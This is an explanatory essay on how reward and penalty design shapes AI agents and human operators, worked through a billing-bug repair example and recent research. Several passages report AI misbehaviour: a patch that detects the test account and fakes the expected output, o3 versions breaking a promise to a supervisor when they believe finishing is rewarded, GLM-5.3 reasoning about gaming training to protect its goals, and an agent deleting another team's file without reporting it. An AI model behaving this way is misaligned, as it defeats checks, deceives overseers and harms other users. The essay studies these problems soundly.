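# Rewarding Results or Charging for Risk and Time: Incentive Design for AI Systems and Their Operators

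## What a payoff can score: results, steps, risk and time

Incentive design means choosing what a person or system gains or loses for what it does. Employers do this with bonuses, piece rates and fines. AI developers do something similar when they train a model by trial and error. They write a rule that scores each attempt at a task, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Such a rule is a payoff, whether it yields points or money. It can reward the result, for example with a bonus for a correct answer. It can also charge for how the agent did the task, for example for a risky step or for every minute spent. These choices favour different behaviour, even when everyone involved wants the same result.

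### A program repair, and the words for it

Suppose a billing program charges customers twice on 29 February. An AI agent receives the bug report and a copy of the code. It searches the files, edits a few, runs some tests and submits a patch (a set of changes to the program). A human developer reads the patch and either accepts it or sends it back. The developer is the operator, meaning a person who uses, checks or supervises an AI system and can accept or override what it does.

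Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies learning by trial and error, has standard terms for most of this. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) defines the agent as the learner or decision-maker. The environment is whatever the agent acts on (the code, the tests, the tools). At each moment the agent observes a state, takes an action such as changing a line of code, and receives a reward, which may well be zero. The policy is how the agent chooses its next action in each state. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, since its weights determine how probable each next command is. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt: every state, every action and the result.

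In reinforcement learning, a coding agent gets a score, sometimes long after the action that mattered, but nobody tells it which line it should have changed, as they would in supervised learning. Training therefore works largely by comparison. In one common method, the model attempts the same bug several times, and each attempt receives a group-relative advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's spread. If one attempt in four earns 1 and the others earn 0, the average is 0.25, so before the division the success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has −0.25. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the actions in the successful attempt more probable and those in the failures less probable.

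Which attempts do best depends on what the payoff scores, when the feedback comes, and whether it adds or subtracts points. People often treat these as one question, partly because the usual examples, a bonus at the end for a correct patch and a penalty after each careless step, differ in all three ways. The repair task allows many other combinations.

| What the payoff scores | When feedback comes | Sign | Example |
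|---|---|---|---|
| Result | At the end | Reward | One point if the final patch works |
| Result | At the end | Charge | One point off for submitting a patch that fails |
| Result so far | At checkpoints | Reward | Points for how well the half-finished program works |
| Way of working | After each step | Reward | A point for reproducing the bug before editing anything |
| Way of working | After each step | Charge | A point off for each command run on the live customer database |
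| Way of working | At the end | Charge | A deduction for the total time used |

### Results and ways of working

An outcome reward depends only on the final result. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the standard outcome reward for program repair, which is 1 if the final patch passes every hidden test and 0 otherwise. An outcome reward that rewards correctness like this is an accuracy bonus. Some hidden tests fail on the original program and should pass after the repair. For the billing bug, one such test might bill a customer on 29 February and check that there is only one charge. Other tests already pass and check that the repair doesn't break anything else.

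Even a designer who cares only about results has to decide what counts as a result. Giving partial credit for the share of tests passed can favor an agent that does nothing over one that fixes the bug, because guard tests usually far outnumber the rest. With 95 guard tests and 5 new ones, an agent that changes nothing scores 95%, while an agent that fixes the bug completely but breaks six guard tests scores 94%. Xu and colleagues warn that such a payoff can discourage agents from making any changes.

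A process penalty depends on how the agent did the task, whatever the result. For example, the repair agent might be penalised for deleting an inconvenient test or editing files unrelated to the bug. To apply the penalty, someone or something has to judge the steps, and recording them is not enough. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) makes the same distinction. Without step labels, the learner can see what happened at each step but isn't told directly whether the step was correct. Labelling the steps is expensive because it takes a human expert or a formal checker. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato and colleagues note that all the methods they compared produced visible reasoning, including those that rewarded only the final answer. Similarly, the repair agent's commands can all be logged without any of them affecting its payoff.

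Scores for method also tend to depend on assumptions about which steps produce good results. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy observe that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to something else. Running the tests before submitting a patch, for example, is a means to a working repair, and an agent that earns a point for every test run could run the tests repeatedly without repairing anything. But some rules about method reflect what people want for its own sake. A company may penalize experiments on live customer data because it objects to the experiments themselves, even if every repair made that way works.

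### Feedback at the end or along the way

Outcome supervision is training feedback on the final result only, while process supervision is feedback on each step of the work. The terms specify both what is scored and when, but published definitions differ in which they emphasize. The formula for outcome supervision in *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers both, giving the last action the score for the final result and every earlier action 0. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) defines the terms by timing, with process supervision supplying a reward at each step while the agent works and outcome supervision revealing only the total for the completed trajectory.

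Under that second definition, training can count as outcome supervision even if the score depends entirely on how the agent works. For example, the repair agent might lose a point for every command it runs on the live database, while the training algorithm receives only the sum.

CodeLift crosses the categories in the other direction, scoring results but giving credit to the stretches of work that produced them. Whenever the agent stops to run its own tests, the method takes a snapshot of the program and scores it with the hidden tests, as if the agent had submitted it. An agent that fixes the double charge at its fortieth action and breaks the invoice printer at its sixtieth gets more credit for the earlier stretch than for the later one. To vary the form of the feedback while holding its source fixed, Lightman and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used one process reward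 model (a model trained to score the individual steps of a solution) to supply step-by-step feedback in one condition and outcome supervision in another.

Payoffs can also be scored at intervals between every step and only the end. *The Critical Horizon* describes labels at every k-th step as a middle case. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, examines rewards for single tokens (words or parts of words), lines of code, whole programs and whole trajectories.

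"Early" feedback may not reach a language model in time to change its current attempt, the way it can for a developer who hears partway through a repair that it is going wrong. CodeLift starts scoring only after the agent has finished its attempt, so a good score for the first stretch changes the weights afterwards and can help only with later attempts.

### Rewards and charges

Most real payoffs have both positive and negative terms. Bista's running example is a group of drones that provide a wireless network. The drones' reward adds a term for quality of service and subtracts terms for energy use, collisions and broken rules, each with a weight that the designer picks. A heavy weight on energy makes the drones save their batteries but serve people badly, while light safety weights allow a policy that breaks the rules.

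Sometimes it makes no difference whether a payoff rewards success or penalizes failure. Scoring a working patch 1 and a broken one 0 leaves the same gap as scoring them 0 and −1, and subtracting the group average makes the two schemes identical. The choice matters once the agent has another option, such as returning the bug unsolved for zero points. Under the first scheme, a wild guess never scores worse than returning the bug. If a broken patch loses a point, a guess with little chance of success scores worse on average than no patch.

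The charge for a wrong answer therefore discourages risk-taking, but it scores the result rather than the method. A careful patch that fails still incurs the full charge, while a reckless one that happens to work incurs none.

A risk cost is a charge for taking a chance of harm or error, and it can fall on the bad result or on the risky step. Suppose the agent tests its patch on the live billing database. A charge on the result deducts points only if customers receive wrong bills, while a charge on the step deducts them every time, even if no harm follows. The phrase "we penalise risk" could describe either rule.

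### Time costs, speed limits and hard limits

"Limiting time" can mean two things with opposite effects. A time cost is a charge for each unit of time, text or tool use, and it pushes the agent to hurry. If each command deducts a hundredth of a point, the agent scores higher for a working patch that took fewer commands. A speed limit slows the work down by capping how fast the agent may act or by requiring a minimum number of steps. For example, the agent might have to run at least three separate checks before submission, or the developer might have to keep a patch open for ten minutes before approving it.

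A deadline caps the total without charging for each turn, so it gives an agent well inside the cap no incentive to finish sooner. *SWE-Master* (2026) combines a deadline with a penalty in training. Early on, agents that repaired software sometimes wrote and rewrote tests without ever submitting a patch, and roughly 20% of attempts ran out of text or turns. The developers responded by submitting the program as it stood at the cut-off, scoring it, and applying a penalty coefficient of 0.5 to these forced submissions. The penalty applies only when an agent fails to stop voluntarily. An agent that submits on its last permitted turn avoids it, whereas a true charge for time would apply to every turn.

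The cap is a hard limit, so unlike a charge, it can't be offset by a larger reward. If an agent loses 5 points for touching the live database and earns 10 for a working patch, it still comes out 5 points ahead when touching the database is the only way to succeed. Raising the charge to 50 removes that gain, but a task worth 60 would still leave the agent ahead. A hard limit works outside the payoff, for example by giving the agent no password for the database. Bista recommends this arrangement for network control, where a reasoning model may propose a route change but a separate safety layer checks it before it takes effect. The drawback is that a hard limit also blocks the rare case in which accessing the live data would have been the right call.

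### Training a model and paying a person

All of this applies as much to the developer who approves the patch as to the agent that wrote it. An employer can pay per bug closed, dock pay for approvals that later cause trouble, require a written checklist, or impose a minimum reading time. Like the trainer, the employer often finds results easier to observe than the quality of the work behind them.

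Pay gives a developer reasons to act, whereas training changes a model's dispositions. The developer already wants money, can read the bonus scheme before starting, and can change tactics the day the scheme changes. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that we should not think of reward in the usual training methods as the model's goal. When a robot earns a reward for putting rubbish in a bin, the update strengthens whatever computations led it to do so ("if there is rubbish ahead, grab it"), and these need not involve reward. The resulting habit can outlast the payoff, so a model that learned caution under a charge may stay cautious in use, where the charge no longer applies.

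*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) describes training as a kind of selection, in which patterns of thought gain influence if they lead to behaviour that training reinforces. For example, suppose a coding agent earns reward for passing tests, some of which contain mistakes. A drive to write correct code will score fairly well, but a drive to pass the tests, including the mistaken ones, will score better, and so will a drive to get reward. If those last two drives produce the same code, they earn the same score. It is therefore an empirical question whether a given model has learned habits or something closer to a desire for the reward itself.

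*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that, late in training, a model's conduct can depend heavily on what it believes the payoff to be. The researchers studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version further on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader, the automated process that scores its work, rewards finishing the task, and the other learned that the grader rewards honesty. Both then faced a coding task in which they had to choose between finishing and keeping a promise to a supervisor. For an early version, the copy that learned finishing was rewarded broke the promise 40% of the time, compared with 24% for the copy that learned honesty was rewarded. For a late version, the figures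 were 87% and 9%. The comparison with a paid person is imperfect, because the researchers instilled these beliefs through more training rather than just telling the model about the grader.

Some models also reason about how training will change them. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, noticed that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally considers, unprompted, that training might reinforce a bad action and make it more likely later. In their examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers shared. A model could use the same reasoning to protect goals its developers don't share, by earning its rewards during training so that training leaves those goals unchanged.

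## How a payoff ranks courses of action

It helps to work out which course of action a payoff ranks highest before asking how a model or a developer will respond to it. For simple payoffs, this only requires multiplying each gain or loss by its probability, adding up the results for each option, and sorting the options by their totals. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) define a preference ordering over policies in this way, ranking them from highest to lowest value, where a policy's value is the total reward it earns on average.

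### Three ways to repair the billing program

Suppose the repair agent can deal with the double charge on 29 February in three ways. Under Careful, it builds a copy of the billing system, fills it with invented customers and runs every test there. Under Brisk, it uses the same copy but runs only the tests that involve dates. Under Shortcut, it works on the live customer database, where it can look up which customers paid twice. Shortcut has the highest chance of producing a correct patch, but also the highest chance of a breach (a leak of customer data).

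| Option | Chance of a correct patch | Chance of a breach | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 1% | 10 minutes |
| Brisk | 85% | 2% | 4 minutes |
| Shortcut | 95% | 10% | 3 minutes |

Suppose a correct patch earns a bonus of 100 points, each breach incurs a charge of 200 points, and each minute incurs a charge of 2 points. When all three apply, Careful averages 0.90 × 100 − 0.01 × 200 − 10 × 2 = 68 points. The same calculation for each option under each payoff gives four different rankings.

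| Payoff | Careful | Brisk | Shortcut | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus only | 90 | 85 | 95 | Shortcut, Careful, Brisk |
| Bonus and breach charge | 88 | 81 | 75 | Careful, Brisk, Shortcut |
| Bonus and time charge | 70 | 77 | 89 | Shortcut, Brisk, Careful |
| Bonus and both charges | 68 | 73 | 69 | Brisk, Shortcut, Careful |

The bonus alone puts Shortcut first because a leak does not affect whether the patch works. In the last row, the two charges together put Brisk first, although neither does so alone and Brisk is not the most accurate, the safest or the fastest option. Careful finishes last in that row, even though the breach charge on its own puts it first. A designer who tested each charge separately would not have predicted either result.

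The breach charge here applies to the bad result. Charging 20 points for the risky step, opening the live database, would lower Shortcut's average by the same 20 points.

### Where the ranking switches

How large does the breach charge have to be before Careful overtakes Shortcut? Write B for the bonus and L for the charge per breach, and leave time out for now. Careful is worth 0.90B − 0.01L and Shortcut 0.95B − 0.10L. Careful comes out ahead when

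0.09L > 0.05B, or L > 0.56B (approximately).

Choosing Careful over Shortcut gives up 5 percentage points of accuracy and avoids 9 percentage points of breach risk, so Careful ranks higher once the charge exceeds five ninths of the bonus, or about 56 points for a bonus of 100. Brisk overtakes Shortcut at 1.25 times the bonus, or 125 points. Any charge between 56 and 125 gives the same ranking (Careful, Shortcut, Brisk), but raising the charge from 50 to 60 changes the best option from Shortcut to Careful.

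A time charge moves these switching points. Careful takes seven minutes longer than Shortcut, so a charge of 2 points a minute puts it another 14 points behind, and it overtakes Shortcut only when the breach charge reaches about 211. This is why 200 was not enough in the last row of the table. At 211, Brisk still ranks above both, and Careful comes first only when the breach charge exceeds 700. A designer who has tuned a payoff for safety and then adds a seemingly modest time charge may need to raise the safety charge more than twelvefold to keep the same course of action first.

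Two payoffs can also rank the three options in the same order but rank a random choice between them differently. With a breach charge of either 200 or 1,000, the order is Careful, Brisk, Shortcut. Suppose the agent tosses a coin to choose between Careful and Shortcut. At a charge of 200, the coin toss is worth 81.5 points, slightly more than Brisk's 81. At a charge of 1,000, it is worth 37.5, far less than Brisk's 65. The rank of a mixture depends on the size of the gaps between the options' values as well as their order. This matters for language models because they usually choose their actions by sampling from probabilities.

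Skalse and colleagues call a pair of reward functions hackable if the functions rank some two policies in opposite orders. They prove that when all policies are allowed, including random ones, any two reward functions form a hackable pair unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. So if a designer's payoff departs at all from what the designer wants, some change in behaviour could almost always raise the score while making things worse. As Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, their definition is conservative, and a training run may never come near the two policies that the functions rank differently.

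### Buying the shortcut back

Only the ratios between the terms affect the ranking. Doubling the bonus and both charges leaves it unchanged, but raising the bonus alone makes every charge smaller relative to the bonus. Suppose the company raises the bonus for a correct patch to 1,000 because an important client is waiting, and leaves the breach charge at 200. The company hasn't decided to care less about leaks, but without a time charge, Careful is now worth 898, Brisk 846 and Shortcut 930. Shortcut ranks first again, as it would at any bonus above 360.

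A hard limit of 5% on the chance of a breach rules out Shortcut at any bonus, but it treats all risks below 5% as equally acceptable, including Brisk's 2% and Careful's 1%. With a bonus of 100 and a charge of 2 points a minute, Brisk scores 77 and Careful 70. A designer who cares about the difference between 1% and 2% also needs a charge for risk. Whichever algorithm enforces the limit, it relies on someone's estimate of the risk, so Shortcut would be allowed if its risk were estimated at 4%.

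Time limits also remove options, but a deadline and a minimum remove different ones. A five-minute deadline removes Careful, the safest option. Under the bonus alone, Shortcut, the most dangerous, still ranks first, at 95 to Brisk's 85. A four-minute minimum removes Shortcut and leaves Careful ahead of Brisk, 90 to 85. The minimum works only because the risky option happens to be the fastest, and only if the agent can't prolong it by waiting. If the agent can finish the job on the live database in three minutes and then wait for one, it meets the minimum and still takes the 10% risk.

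### Paying for success or charging for failure

The company could deduct 100 points for a failed patch instead of awarding 100 for a correct one. Careful is then worth −10, Brisk −15 and Shortcut −5. Each figure is 100 lower than under the bonus, so the ranking is the same, provided the agent has to attempt the repair.

If the system can decline for zero points, declining is the worst option under the bonus, since the lowest-earning alternative, Brisk, still earns 85. Declining is the best option under the charge, because every alternative loses points, and Shortcut, which loses the least, loses 5 on average. Charging 100 points for declining as well would restore the original order. Payoffs that reward right answers and charge for wrong ones fall in between, and answering beats declining only when the system's confidence is above a level that depends on the two amounts.

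Adding a constant to the reward at every step raises the same issue. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) relies on the best policy staying the same when every reward is shifted by a constant. This holds when the agent can't affect the number of steps, because a constant k over n steps adds kn to every policy's total. If the agent can affect the number of steps, longer attempts collect more of the constant. When the repair agent gets 2 points per minute on top of the original bonus, the totals are 110 for Careful, 101 for Shortcut and 93 for Brisk.

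*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for learning algorithms, includes a simple test environment with three states. The agent can move back and forth between two of them until time runs out, or enter the third, which ends the attempt. The environment has two versions that differ only in the reward for each step. If each step earns +1, the best policy is to keep moving until time runs out, but if each step earns −1, the best policy is to end the attempt at once.

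Real training runs show both effects. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) studied agents that learn from demonstrations and are rewarded for behaving like the demonstrator. In every environment, agents whose rewards were always positive failed to learn the task and always ran to the time limit. Always-negative rewards worked well in environments where completing the task was the only way to end an attempt. In GoToDoor, where attempts could end in other ways, negative rewards led to shorter attempts but fewer successes, so some agents were apparently ending attempts early without completing the task.

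*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* describes the same problem for simulated bodies, where attempts usually end as soon as the body strays outside a permitted region. If each moment reduces the payoff, straying immediately can be a good strategy. The 2019 paper mentions two remedies, a penalty for ending the attempt or an "alive bonus" for every moment it continues, though either can be too large or too small.

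Designers who learn a reward from human judgements may not know what constant it includes. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers a way of fitting human preferences in which adding a constant to the learned function does not change how well it explains the data. If designers then use that function as a reward in tasks of varying length, the arbitrary constant can determine whether stopping is desirable. The paper proposes treating a finished attempt as continuing forever at zero reward, which gives the constant a reference point.

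### Step rewards that cancel out

Designers often want to reward individual steps because a learner rewarded only at the end may take a very long time to find out what works. But the added rewards can change which policy is best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives the example of a cyclist on a row of four positions. The cyclist loses 1 point for each move along the row and earns 100 for moving from the last position to the goal. A designer then adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so the cyclist gains a point each time it goes forward and back, and it can do this forever. Similarly, in a 1998 experiment, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for driving towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away, and it rode in circles around the starting point.

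Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of step reward that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to each move from s to the next state s′ the amount

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This method, called potential-based shaping, uses a discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 1 there is no discounting, and the step reward is the gain or loss in potential. For the cyclist, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the row still add 3 points to a move forward, but they now also take 3 from a move back. A loop of one move forward and one back earns 2 − 4 = −2, the same as before the designer added any points.

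The guarantee comes from a sum in which nearly everything cancels. Over three undiscounted steps, the added rewards are

(Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + (Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so the discounted sum of the added rewards over T steps is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the potential is zero wherever an attempt can end, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which is the same for every policy that starts from s₀. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the added rewards therefore leave the whole ordering of policies unchanged, including which is best. The differences in expected payoff between policies don't change either, so the ordering also holds for mixtures such as the coin toss between Careful and Shortcut.

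For the billing repair, the designer might set the potential at 0 initially, 20 once the agent has reproduced the bug, 50 once its patch passes its own tests, and 0 again after submission. An agent that goes through both stages receives +20, then +30, then −50. An agent that skips both receives nothing extra. The totals remain 90, 85 and 95. Every way of finishing after the patch passes its tests incurs the same −50, so the deduction does not act as a punishment for submitting. Bahrpeyma (2026) similarly notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that single moves within a loop may earn extra reward, but no policy can raise its overall total by going round the loop.

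By contrast, a plain bonus of 20 for reproducing the bug, which the agent keeps, can change the ranking. If Careful includes that step and Shortcut doesn't, Careful rises to 110 and overtakes Shortcut. But an agent could also reproduce the bug and then work on the live database, for a higher score of 115. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that one-off milestone bonuses like this can't accumulate through repetition but can still change which attempts score best. Bonuses repeated at every step are worse, since they can favour longer attempts.

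If the potential of 50 for a tested patch stays in place after submission, the agent in effect gets a 50-point bonus for testing. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) traces the problem to the leftover term, γᵀΦ(s_T), which depends on where the attempt ends. The usual remedy is to set the potential to zero at every possible ending. Klassen's cyclist can keep a potential of 9 at the goal only because every completed route ends there and gains the same 9 points.

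Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added step reward may make a worse policy rank highest unless the designer knows more about the task. Potential-based shaping is therefore the safe choice for a designer who knows little about the task, though other step rewards may be harmless in a particular case.

Yi and Song (2026), in *HarnessMDP*, applied this reasoning to the controller, the software that decides when a language model should look something up, check its work or submit. They showed that a bonus for an action such as checking can change the best policy, so they trained their controller on final scores alone. On simulated retail-service tasks, the controller learned to check before submitting in 17.2% of attempts, up from none, and accuracy rose by 18.2 percentage points. Requiring a check every time raised accuracy by only 0.1 points. Across all eight settings,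 compulsory checking changed accuracy by between −2.3 and +0.3 points, though it slightly outperformed the learned controller in three of them. Yi and Song required these checks rather than rewarding them, so their results show how much automatic checking helps but are only indirect evidence of how an agent would respond to a bonus.

The guarantee can also weaken in language-model training. *TACO* (2026) rewards tool use by the difference between a probe's scores at two points in an attempt, which has the form of a change in potential. But the training method normalises these rewards across a group of attempts, and the probe only approximates how promising each state is. *TACO* therefore treats the theorem as support for its design and does not claim that the best policy is certain to remain the best.

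Shaping does not help a company that objects to Shortcut, because Shortcut ranks first under the bonus alone and shaping keeps it there. To move Shortcut down, the company needs a charge or a limit that changes the ranking. It can then add shaping to the corrected payoff to speed up learning.

### When the best action stays on top

A designer who cares only about getting the best result doesn't need to preserve the whole ranking. *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) gives the exact condition for step rewards to be safe for this purpose. At every point in an attempt, each action that is best for total step reward from then on must also be among the best for the final result. An action can score low on its own step and still be best for total step reward if later steps make up for it. The order of the inferior actions can change freely.

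Suppose the bonus-only values, 95 for Shortcut, 90 for Careful and 85 for Brisk, measure the final result. Step rewards that lower Careful to 80 and raise Brisk to 89 swap those two but still satisfy the condition, because Shortcut stays first. Step rewards that raise only Careful, by 5, create a tie, so an agent that maximises its score may choose either Careful or Shortcut. If they raise it by 6, Careful comes first and the condition fails. Wu and colleagues also prove a rule of thumb that needs less detail, which is that the best action stays best if step rewards change every option's value by less than half the gap between the best and the next best. The gap here is 5, so Shortcut stays first if every change is smaller than 2.5 points.

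The experiments tested whether trained models follow these rankings. An agent had to work out which of four hidden possibilities was true by consulting six unreliable tools, each with a cost, before answering. The task was small enough to calculate the best plan exactly. The researchers trained small models with different rewards and compared their choices in 1,024 situations where the best plan and a planner that looks only one step ahead would act differently. Models rewarded for the final result matched the best plan 88.7% of the time. Models rewarded for the immediate progress from each tool call matched it 11.4% of the time and matched the one-step planner 86.5% of the time. A third group received step rewards built from potential-based shaping, with small disturbances that left the best actions unchanged, and matched the best plan 87.9% of the time.

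So step-by-step feedback itself did little harm. The problem was scoring each step only for its immediate result, which undervalues a tool whose main use is to show which tool to consult next. The short-sighted models do not seem to have lacked information, since the researchers could recover the state of the evidence from these models' internal activity almost as accurately as from that of the models trained on results.

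Wu and colleagues then increased the credit each action received for later progress, from 0 (none) to 1 (full credit). As the credit rose from 0.5 to 0.7, the models went from mostly matching the short-sighted planner to mostly matching the best plan. The reward's ranking of actions switched in the same range. Violations of the ordering condition disappeared between 0.90 and 0.95, and beyond that the models' choices hardly changed. When the researchers fine-tuned a small pretrained language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on descriptions of the tools in ordinary language, the contrast between final-result and one-step rewards remained. In all of these tests, the prompt stated how reliable each tool was, and the step scores came from hand-written formulas. A process reward model that learned its scores from data will make less regular mistakes, which the experiments did not cover.

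## Paying for correct results

In Wu and colleagues' experiments, some of the models that planned best learned from the final result alone. Developers train large language models similarly when a program can check the answer, as with a sum, a formal proof or a software patch. The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Its effect on the model depends on how the training algorithm uses it to change the weights.

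### From a checked answer to a changed model

In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method, each round of training has four steps.

1. The model makes several attempts at the same problem. It picks each word at random according to its current probabilities, so the attempts differ.
2. A checker scores each attempt. For a maths problem, it compares the final answer with the known one. For the billing bug, it runs the hidden tests.
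3. The algorithm computes each attempt's group-relative advantage, with the standard deviation of the group's rewards as the measure of spread.
4. The algorithm adjusts the weights. The larger an attempt's advantage, positive or negative, the stronger the push on the words and commands in it.

Suppose the repair agent makes eight attempts and two pass. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. In general, if a share p of the attempts succeed, the advantage is √((1 − p)/p) for each success and −√(p/(1 − p)) for each failure.

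| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |

Training pushes hardest on an attempt that is the only success or the only failure among the eight. If all eight get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Multiplying the bonus by 100 results in exactly the same training. The two successes earn 100 points each, so the average rises to 25 and the standard deviation to 43.3. The advantage of a success is still 75 / 43.3 = 1.73, and that of a failure is still −0.58. Some versions of the method don't divide by the standard deviation. In those versions, the advantages grow a hundredfold but push in the same direction, so the effect is like taking larger training steps.

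This holds only when the bonus is the whole payoff. Suppose one of the two successful attempts opened the live customer database and was charged half a point for it. With a bonus of 1, that attempt has an advantage of 0.90 and the other success has 2.33. With a bonus of 100, the advantages are 1.73 and 1.74, so the algorithm reinforces the two attempts almost equally.

### Two routes to the same score

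Suppose both of the agent's successful patches pass every hidden test, but one corrects how the program handles leap days, while the other detects the customer account used in the tests and returns the expected total. Both get 1.73 because the checker evaluates only the result. Similarly, a nearly correct repair that fails one test gets −0.58, the same score as an attempt that changed nothing.

Reasoning that reaches the right answer by luck can also receive the full reward. A model that guesses at random on four-option questions gets two out of eight right on average, and the algorithm reinforces whatever reasoning came before those two guesses. Much of this cancels out over many questions, because each correct guess has a weight of 1.73 and each of the six wrong ones has a weight of −0.58. Flawed reasoning does more damage when it regularly leads to the right answer, which is why Uesato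 and colleagues (2022) measured the reasoning errors behind correct answers as well as the answers themselves.

An exploit that reliably passes doesn't cancel out. Suppose four of the eight attempts try to repair the program and one succeeds, while the other four target the test account and all pass. With five passes out of eight, each success gets an advantage of 0.77 and each failure gets −1.29. The genuine repairs average −0.77 and the exploits average +0.77, so training makes the agent less likely to attempt a genuine repair. This gets worse with harder bugs, because if no genuine repair works and a single exploit passes, the exploit gets 2.65, the largest advantage possible in a group of eight.

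### Does training on results favour shortcuts?

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, argue that it does, using information theory, the mathematics of how much one thing reveals about another. They distinguish the logical structure that leads to a problem's answer, C, from a surface pattern that happens to go with the right answer in the training problems, S. For example, if every training problem containing the word "altogether" calls for addition, a model can add the numbers without working out the problem's logic.

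The argument makes two assumptions. The first is that, on the training problems, C adds nothing to S as a predictor of the reward R, which Chen and colleagues write as R ⊥ C | S. The second is that S is much easier to learn than C. A model that has learned S already collects nearly all the available reward, so it gains almost nothing by learning C as well, and training tends to settle on the easier pattern. In the exact case, the model's internal representation Z satisfies

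I(Z; C | S) = 0,

meaning that Z carries no information about the logical structure beyond what the surface pattern already gives.

More training data of the same kind would not help such a model. Let η be the share of problem types on which the shortcut works, and δ the model's lowest average error on the others. Then the model's average error on new problems is at least (1 − η)δ. If the shortcut works on 80% of problem types and δ is 0.5, the average error can't fall below 0.1.

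The conclusion depends mostly on the first assumption. If that assumption holds exactly, nothing in the reward could teach the model C, so the conclusion is close to true by definition. The assumption seems plausible for a narrow set of textbook exercises or a weak test suite that one trick can pass, but much less plausible for varied, difficult problems with long numerical answers, where no surface pattern predicts the answer and so little besides reasoning earns the reward.

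The second assumption has a different problem. Chen and colleagues define ease of learning by how many examples a model needs when it starts from random weights, but reinforcement learning on a language model starts after pretraining on huge amounts of text, which may already have taught the model the relevant reasoning. In addition, the theorem shows only that a shortcut solution exists and earns nearly full reward. The claim that training will find it depends on a general preference for easier solutions. Chen and colleagues accept that their conclusion weakens when the shortcut is hard to learn or the reasoning is simple.

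The experiment used 472 competition problems from the MATH dataset. A language model rewrote each one to change a rule, for example so that addition comes before multiplication. With outcome supervision, Qwen2.5-7B solved 79.2% of the ordinary problems but only 43.6% of the changed ones. With process supervision, it solved 81.1% of the ordinary problems and 73.4% of the changed ones. Two other small models showed the same pattern. The outcome-supervised models often restated the new rule correctly and then calculated with the old one.

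These are large differences, but the "shortcut" here is the normal order of operations, which is correct in ordinary mathematics and which the models learned in pretraining. The experiment compares two kinds of supervision without a baseline for the models before either, so it can't show whether outcome rewards created the habit or just failed to remove it. Chen and colleagues also note that the gap between ordinary and changed problems grew with model size, from 29.9 percentage points for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to 35.6 for the 7-billion one. But the larger model also did better on the changed problems, at 43.6% against 38.1%, so the wider gap looks more like faster progress on the familiar task than a growing dependence on shortcuts.

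### How often current agents cheat

Flawed reasoning behind a correct answer can be hard to detect. Exploiting a checker tends to leave clearer traces, and several groups now measure how often agents do it. The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which includes a test of cheating on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Gemini 3.8 Flash ranked last at 62.8%, as Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

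According to Faisal, Gray Swan's definition covers fooling a checker, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary on the way to a goal. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of program files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

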